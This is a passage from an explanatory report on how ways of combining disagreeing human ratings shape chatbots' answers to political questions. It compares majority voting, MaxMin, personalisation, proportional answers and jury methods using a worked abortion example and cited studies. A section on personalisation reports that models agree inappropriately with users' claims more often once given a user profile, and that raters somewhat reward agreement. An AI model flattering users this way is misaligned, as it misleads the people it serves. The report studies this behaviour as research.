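3. A program learned rules that reproduced those labels, for example that a conversation is unsafe when two particular features occur together.
4. The researchers compared the group's rules with rules learned from the overall majority label, and counted the conversations that only the group's rules flagged.

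Most groups had their own rules that identified conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. Training a system on the majority label would leave out these objections. The rules identified fewer such objections for women, white raters, Gen Z and people with college degrees. Oesterling and colleagues say these were the largest groups in their categories, so their views had already shaped the majority label.

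Some of the differences between raters concern how a chatbot should respond. In one conversation, the user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot praises the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Presumably both groups think the Earth is round, so they seem to disagree about whether a chatbot may politely change the subject.

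The study is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about political answers. Its labels are about safety, so they don't record whether anyone liked a chatbot's stance. The rules can also add only reasons to call a reply unsafe, never reasons to call it safe. If young raters saw nothing wrong with a political opinion that the majority had flagged, this comparison wouldn't show the disagreement.

Some of the recovered judgements may also be noise. The 123 raters in the analysis include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work. The researchers also seem to have counted the matches on the same 350 conversations they used to learn the rules, which makes it easier for a rule to fit by luck. They also found raters who had misread the task and judged the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's last reply. Using the majority label rightly removes mistakes like that, but it also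 removes the objection to changing the subject and leaves no record of either.

### Whose opinions earn high rewards

*Reward Model Perspectives* examines whose opinions finished reward models favour, using seven open models and 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Each model gave a reward to every possible answer, and a formula turned the rewards for each question into percentages that sum to 100. The closer these percentages were to a group's survey answers, the better the model matched that group.

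How closely the answers matched people's views overall depended mostly on which model was tested, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was more stable. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 (1 would mean that every model placed the groups in the same order), and it reached 0.83 for political parties. People from the American South and people with less formal education were among the best matched, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst.

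Nearly equal rewards could explain this pattern even if training had not discarded the views of people at the extremes. When a reward model gives two replies nearly equal rewards, the formula predicts a split close to 50–50. That prediction will match a group that splits 55–45 well and a group that splits 95–5 badly, whichever side the group is on. Models that barely distinguish between the replies would therefore tend to match divided groups better, and the groups would come out in the same order across models. The study does not rule this out.

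The comparison also does not show that majority labels or pooling caused the differences. The models came from several developers, and the comparison does not include the raters who trained them, so the models might match a group badly because few of its members were among those raters. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024.

The study tried to correct the mismatch by telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, or by giving them a short description of such a person. This barely changed how well they matched the group, and most models did better without the instruction. If that holds for newer models, developers can't count on recovering a minority's view by prompting the reward model for it.

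### Some answer has to be the default

A company still has to choose how its chatbot responds when a user asks about abortion, even if the choice is to refuse, and every option will disappoint somebody. In the starkest case, given by Brodkey and colleagues, two equally large groups prefer opposite answers, and each values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. A chatbot that treats everyone alike achieves an average value of 0.5 whichever answer it gives, even if it alternates between them.

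The worked vote allows a rough division of the loss into two parts. If each side received its own one-sided answer, average approval would be 0.746. Giving everyone the balanced answer, the best of the three single answers, lowers approval by 0.060 to 0.686. Giving everyone the vote's winner instead lowers it by another 0.048 to 0.638. The reply that some loss is unavoidable is correct about the first drop, but choosing the balanced answer would avoid the second.

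Gölz and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. They define a method's distortion as the best average value that a single policy could achieve, divided by the average value the method actually achieves, in the worst possible case. If each rater makes one comparison, every method has a worst case of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 5 when β is 10. This loss comes from the comparisons themselves, because they contain too little information about strength. But ordinary reward-model training has a worst case at least about twice as bad when β is large. When the chatbot must also stay close to its starting behaviour, the worst case can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, stays at the unavoidable minimum as the number of comparisons grows.

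These worst cases cover every possible population, including very strange ones. In the worked vote, the ratio is only 0.686 / 0.638, or about 1.08. Nash learning wouldn't improve it, because the liberal answer wins every head-to-head vote and Nash learning would choose it too. A method with a better worst-case guarantee can therefore still leave an ordinary political minority with an answer it dislikes.

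There is also a case for deliberately ignoring how strongly raters feel. Most people understand the rule of one rater, one vote, and a company can't easily check whether someone who claims to be outraged really is. If stronger feelings counted for more, raters would have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who use their Pell Grant example to make the opposite point, accept that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A company could reasonably decide on these grounds to let the liberal answer win.

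It could do that without reducing the votes to majority labels first. Keeping the split has some benefit even when it doesn't change which answer wins. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tested this on severity ratings of cyberbullying posts. A model that predicted the spread of the ratings matched both men's and women's judgements better than one trained on majority labels, although the gap between the two groups stayed the same. Models with equal accuracy on the majority label could also differ greatly in how well they matched the full spread, so a developer who checks a model only against majority labels would not notice how much of the disagreement it had lost.

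If the company also recorded the raters' positions and approval scores, it could see that the liberal answer raises approval slightly for each of the 60% who prefer it and lowers approval by over three times as much for each of the other 40%. It could then redo the calculation if its users turned out to be evenly divided.

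## Which ways of combining ratings keep the minority's view, and at what cost?

The liberal answer won the vote in the worked example because 60% of the raters preferred it, but a company could combine the same ratings in other ways. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe three kinds of AI system that reflect disagreement. An Overton pluralistic system, named after the "Overton window" of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time, presents every reasonable view in its response. A steerable system can adopt a particular perspective, such as the user's. A distributional system gives each answer as often as people in some population would give it.

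The table applies these ideas, along with the majority vote, to the same three answers and the same 60–40 pool.

| Way of combining the ratings | Answer given | Liberals' approval | Conservatives' approval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Liberal | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Highest average, best score for the worse-off side, or equal approval | Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Personalised, user's side always known | Each side's own | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
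| Personalised, side guessed correctly 90% of the time | Usually each side's own | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Matched to the population | Liberal 60% of the time, conservative 40% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

On these figures, personalised answers please people most, and matching the population pleases them least. The methods also need different data and give very different results for people like Anna, who wants a frank opinion.

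### One balanced answer for everyone

The balanced answer applies Overton pluralism to two views instead of the whole range. It has the highest average approval, so a company that averages scores will choose it. Averaging requires scores rather than votes, and it assumes that one person's 0.7 means the same as another's. Averaging also stops protecting the minority once liberals make up more than about 78% of the raters.

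Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, protect a minority of any size by maximising the approval of whichever group is worst off. The lowest group score is 0.47 for the liberal answer, 0.48 for the conservative one and 0.68 for the balanced one, so the balanced answer wins. Raters don't have to say which group they belong to, but the data must show which choices came from the same person. The method works like this:

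1. Start with several reward models, one for each group that the developers expect to find.
2. Assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each model on its own raters, then repeat the assignment until nobody changes group.
4. Train the chatbot. At each step, find the group whose reward model gives the chatbot's answers the lowest average reward, and adjust the chatbot to raise it.

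To test this, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the majority outnumbered the minority by ten to one, an ordinary reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42% of the time, worse than guessing. A chatbot trained with that reward model beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The MaxMin chatbot's win rates were 57.5% by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. The test used only 50 prompts, so these win rates are rough.

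The majority lost nothing in that test, but it might in politics. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A review can easily be both, but no answer can argue both for and against legal abortion. MaxMin does well in the worked example only because there is a balanced answer that both sides like. Without it, the method could do no better than alternate, giving the conservative answer about 52% of the time and the liberal one 48%, which would leave each side with an average approval of 0.61. It would do this whether liberals were 60% of the pool or 99%, because group size doesn't affect the method. If there were 99 liberals and one conservative, giving everyone the balanced answer would lower each liberal's approval by 0.06 to raise the conservative's by 0.21.

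Step 2 may also group raters by something other than their politics, because it sorts them by whatever best explains their choices. Most disagreements in everyday preference data concern things like length and format, so the method could easily find one group that likes long answers and another that likes short ones. Conservatives might be spread across both groups, in which case the method wouldn't protect the political views they share. *MPO* (2025) adds that training several reward models takes a lot of computing power and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable.

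Maximum equal approval, the rule from PARETO, also chooses the balanced answer, but developers have to know each rater's position on the issue to apply it.

All three rules give Anna an answer that she scores 3 out of 5. They do less for someone who rejects balance, like the PARETO participant who said there were not two sides to school vouchers. If such people form their own group, MaxMin's choice can change sharply. Suppose that 5% of raters are liberals who score the liberal answer 0.9, the balanced one 0.2 and the conservative one 0. The lowest group scores for the three answers, in the same order, are now 0.47, 0.20 and 0. If the chatbot can give only one answer, MaxMin would therefore choose the liberal one for everyone. Average approval would still favour the balanced answer, but only by 0.66 to 0.65. Small groups therefore have a strong reason to exaggerate their ratings under MaxMin.

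Chua and colleagues object that a method designed for diversity can still lose that diversity by selecting a single target answer. A balanced answer partly avoids this problem because it contains both views, but it leaves out anyone who holds neither. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an answer could also include how much support each view has, which would help when one view is much weaker than the other. They add that current models are bad at this.

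### A different answer for each user

A steerable chatbot could give liberals the liberal answer and conservatives the conservative one. To do that, developers need a reward model that can represent individual people's preferences. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a method that learns a few shared reward functions and describes each person by how much weight they give each one.

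The four invented raters show how this works. Suppose that one function records which side an answer supports (1 for legal abortion, −1 for illegal, 0 for neither). Another records whether it takes a side at all (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). A rater's score is then

score = baseline + (weight on side × side) + (weight on stance-taking × stance-taking)

| Rater | Baseline | Weight on side | Weight on stance-taking |
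|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Carla and David | 5 | 0 | −4 |

These weights reproduce all 12 original scores. Ben gives the pro-legal opinion 3 − 2 = 1 and Carla gives it 5 − 4 = 1, so the same low score has two explanations. Freedman acknowledges that the functions a program learns from real data are rarely this easy to interpret. Freedman also cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights. For abortion, those ten would have to include opinions from both sides as well as balanced answers.

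Correcting for harsh and generous scorers is easier but doesn't achieve the same thing. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, took a reward model trained on PRISM and adjusted its output for each participant:

predicted score = slope × reward + offset

The method estimates a slope and offset for each person, and pulls both towards the average when there is little data. This reduced the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on PRISM's 100-point scale. But a positive slope never changes the order of two answers, so the model still correctly predicted which answer a person preferred only 68% of the time. If it ranked the liberal answer first for everyone, it would still do so after the correction. Raj also found that traits such as age, region and education couldn't replace the individual estimates. Only gender had a clear effect, and it explained about 2% of the variation in people's offsets.

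Predicting what one person wants is hard in general. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no reward model reached 76% accuracy in predicting individual users' preferences. Guessing a user's side on abortion is a different task, but a chatbot would have to guess correctly about 78% of the time to do better than the balanced answer. It could avoid guessing by giving a one-sided answer only when a user asks for one.

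Personalisation also can't fully give Anna and Ben what they want. Both want to know what the chatbot thinks, but a chatbot that tells Anna "yes" and Ben "no" isn't being frank with either of them. It could instead personalise only whether it states an opinion, giving one to Anna and Ben and a balanced answer to Carla and David. But then it would have to give Anna and Ben the same opinion, and one of them would score the answer 1.

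### Should a chatbot tell people what they already believe?

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on combined ratings serves an average user who doesn't exist. She also argues that personalisation helps people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. In the worked example, personalised answers raise approval by 0.06 over the balanced answer among both liberals and conservatives, which supports this second claim as far as approval goes.

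She replies to people who fear manipulation that a single chatbot manipulates people too, by pushing everyone towards the same norms. She cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. If that is right, balanced answers may make people less willing to take a position in a dispute, as well as informing them about it.

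The main worry about personalised chatbots is that they will agree with users when they shouldn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that invited agreement. They compared 14 models' replies with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. An automated grader counted agreement as inappropriate only when the claim needed correction or qualification, so replies were not marked down simply for respecting a user's values.

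Adding the user's profile increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to who the user was and not just to extra text. The users were artificial and some of the models are now old, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in real conversations. But the range suggests that developers can largely prevent the increase.

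Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked whether human raters reward agreement. In three preference datasets, they compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Gap for all claims | Gap for contested moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters acting as users) | 10.6 points | 14.7 points |
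| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 8.6 points | 19.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 1.5 points | 3.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. But the preference is stronger for contested moral claims, which are closer to this report's subject. This gives some support to Timoneda's suspicion that training on human preferences teaches assistants to side with their users. The size of this effect seems to depend on who the raters are and what developers ask them to do.

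A chatbot that knows only a user's identity has to rely on stereotypes to guess their opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes models that follow an opinion the user has stated from models that infer an opinion from an identity label and then move towards it. Most PARETO participants held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions, so this inference will often be wrong.

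Gârbacea agrees that many of these dangers are real, including filter bubbles and users becoming stuck in their current values, and she proposes limits on personalisation. She considers tone, length and technical level suitable for personalisation, but thinks factual accuracy should be the same for everyone. On topics that involve values, she would allow personalisation only with transparency, user control and safeguards against reinforcing harmful patterns. She also notes that many people would prefer not to live in a filter bubble, and that a chatbot could learn this preference too.

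She would personalise things that mainly affect the user and keep the rest the same for everyone, but a person's views on abortion or deportation affect other people through their vote. Her case for personalising is therefore much stronger for style than for abortion. PARETO's scores can't settle the question, because participants rated how much they liked one answer and weren't asked whether they would approve of a chatbot that told their neighbour the opposite.

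### Answers in proportion to the population

A distributional chatbot would give the liberal answer to 60% of users and the conservative answer to 40%, regardless of who asked. Conservatives' approval would be 0.58, compared with 0.47 under the majority vote. But 48% of users would get a one-sided answer that opposes their view. Anna would always get a clear stance, but 40% of the time it would be the one she rejects. Although both sides like the balanced answer, it would never appear, because nobody in the pool ranks it first.

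Sorensen and colleagues recommend this kind of system mainly for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey before paying people to take it. It suits that use because a simulation in which everyone gave the balanced answer would be wrong. But a person who asks one question about abortion sees only one answer, so they don't benefit from the variety across other people's chats.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward functions so that the share of functions scoring one answer above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the worked example, two functions are enough, a liberal one with a weight of 0.6 and a conservative one with a weight of 0.4. Developers need several ratings for each pair of answers, but the method has the advantage that they don't need to know who gave them.

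Because of this anonymity, very different populations can produce the same shares. In both populations below, 60% of people prefer the liberal answer to the balanced one, 60% prefer the balanced answer to the conservative one, and 60% prefer the liberal answer to the conservative one.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Two camps | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal, balanced, conservative | 60% | 20% |
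| Liberal, conservative, balanced | 0% | 20% |
| Balanced, liberal, conservative | 0% | 20% |
| Balanced, conservative, liberal | 0% | 20% |
| Conservative, liberal, balanced | 0% | 20% |
| Conservative, balanced, liberal | 40% | 0% |

Nobody in the two camps puts the balanced answer first, but 40% of people in the five groups do. So reward functions that fit the shares perfectly could produce a chatbot that never gives the balanced answer or one that gives it 40% of the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that no method can recover the true population from such data.

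*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2025) offers a compromise between matching the population's split of opinion and always giving the answer that wins every head-to-head vote. In the worked example, that would mean choosing to give the liberal answer somewhere between 60% and 100% of the time. The balanced answer appears at neither end of that range.

### Choosing who sits on the jury

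*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person using the system choose whose judgement counts. A trained model predicts how each rater would label a new item. The user decides how many jury seats each group gets, for example six women and six men, and the program fills the seats with raters from those groups and predicts their labels. It repeats this with many juries and reports a typical verdict. The method needs each rater's individual labels and any traits the user wants to assign seats by.

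Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the raters in a large existing dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The study was about toxicity, so it doesn't show how much juries would change a chatbot's political answers.

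Including people with a minority view on the jury doesn't guarantee that they'll influence the result. In the worked example, a jury of seven liberals and five conservatives would vote for the liberal answer every time. If the same jurors gave approval scores and the program averaged them, the balanced answer would win, and it would keep winning until ten of the twelve were liberals. The jury could also include someone who wants frank opinions, but only if the company had asked raters whether they want them.

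Freedman combines juries with personalised reward models. Each juror's model ranks several possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. In her tests with simulated raters, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could change the result substantially. An invented jury of 100 shows why the rule matters:

- 40 rank the liberal answer first, then the balanced one
- 35 rank the conservative answer first, then the balanced one
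- 25 rank the balanced answer first, then the liberal one

Head to head, the balanced answer beats the liberal one by 60 to 40 and the conservative one by 65 to 35. It still loses under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. The balanced answer is eliminated first, and the liberal answer then beats the conservative one by 65 to 35. Freedman has good reason to use instant-runoff voting as her main rule, because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the outcome, and language models produce many near-copies. But the rule can eliminate an answer early because few people rank it first, even if everyone else ranks it second.

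### When training keeps every rating

Most of these methods have had only small tests, often with simulated raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment with real people, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypical bias, sensitivity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed on roughly 85% of the answers.

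The researchers then handled the disagreement over toxicity in five ways and trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version of the data. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how toxic their outputs were. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the same models before this training, where a more negative number means less toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
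|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average of the ratings, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority label | −0.158 |
| One rater's label | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using majority labels (0.242 / 0.158 = 1.53). The rounded average did about as well as keeping every rating, although it discards who disagreed and by how much. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the benefit may have come from using everyone's rating in some form, whether or not the disagreement was preserved. Using majority labels wastes many ratings on a five-point scale, since three raters can easily choose three different points and leave no majority.

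The amount of data may also matter. The 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 different answers, and keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed would leave about 260. That could explain much of the poor result in the last row. The amount of data is less likely to explain the gap between averages and majority labels, because both give at most one label per answer.

The 53% figure can't be applied to political answers. The researchers could measure success on a single scale because nearly everyone wants less toxicity, but people don't agree on which direction answers about abortion should move. The researchers also didn't ask whether raters in the minority liked the new models better, so it's unclear whether the method that reduced toxicity most also served those raters best.

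Ali and colleagues also trained models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. The difference was 0.035, less than half the gap between keeping every rating and using majority labels (0.084). Agreement on toxicity within the groups was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 for conservatives and 0.44 for Black raters, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings would conflict with the views of many conservatives.

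No published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot on people's ratings of political stances while preserving their disagreement. Two experiments come close. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trains models to be even-handed, but the ratings come from an AI judge. Answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example get the highest reward, and unhelpful answers get no reward, which discourages evasion. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to include several perspectives in one answer. PARETO's 29,736 readings could supply the missing human ratings. Researchers could train one chatbot on average approval and another on the worse-off side's approval, then show both to new participants from each side.

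### Does every preference deserve weight?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that ratings range from stable preferences, to weak ones that people form while answering, to responses that reflect no preference at all, and that developers should work out where a rating falls in this range before deciding how to combine it with others. This matters most for methods that protect small groups. A few careless raters have little effect on a majority vote, but MaxMin could treat them as a group and optimize for their ratings.

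Other raters sincerely prefer answers that make false claims. Sorensen and colleagues include only reasonable views, meaning those with some evidence or considerable public support, and they allow developers to add further restrictions for safety. Gârbacea would not let anyone personalise the facts. A company could follow both by removing answers with false claims before counting raters' approval. Someone would still have to decide which claims are false, and raters whose claims were rejected might well call that decision political.

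Halpern and colleagues offer a test that involves no such judgement, which is to drop reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often. They prove that developers who do this can still match the population's preferences fairly well. But rarity is a poor guide to what is reasonable. Suppose a dataset covers a single dispute, with two camps that rank every answer in opposite orders. If developers drop any function that disagrees with people more than three times as often as the best one does, they will drop the smaller camp's function whenever that camp makes up less than a quarter of the population. In many places, people who opposed slavery were once a smaller minority than that. Freedman makes the related point that an AI trained on the values of 1956 and never updated would now seem repressive. Her juries can admit new members with little retraining, because the shared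 reward functions stay fixed and only the new members' weights have to be learned.

Preferences about what other people should read are the hardest to weigh. The participant who thought the school voucher debate had only one side was rating an answer to someone else's question. If this person asked for the case against vouchers, a chatbot could write it, and nobody else would lose anything. Using the same rating to set the default answer would help withhold the opposing argument from people who hadn't asked for a one-sided answer. A company could reasonably give that preference full weight in the person's own chats and much less in deciding what everyone else sees.
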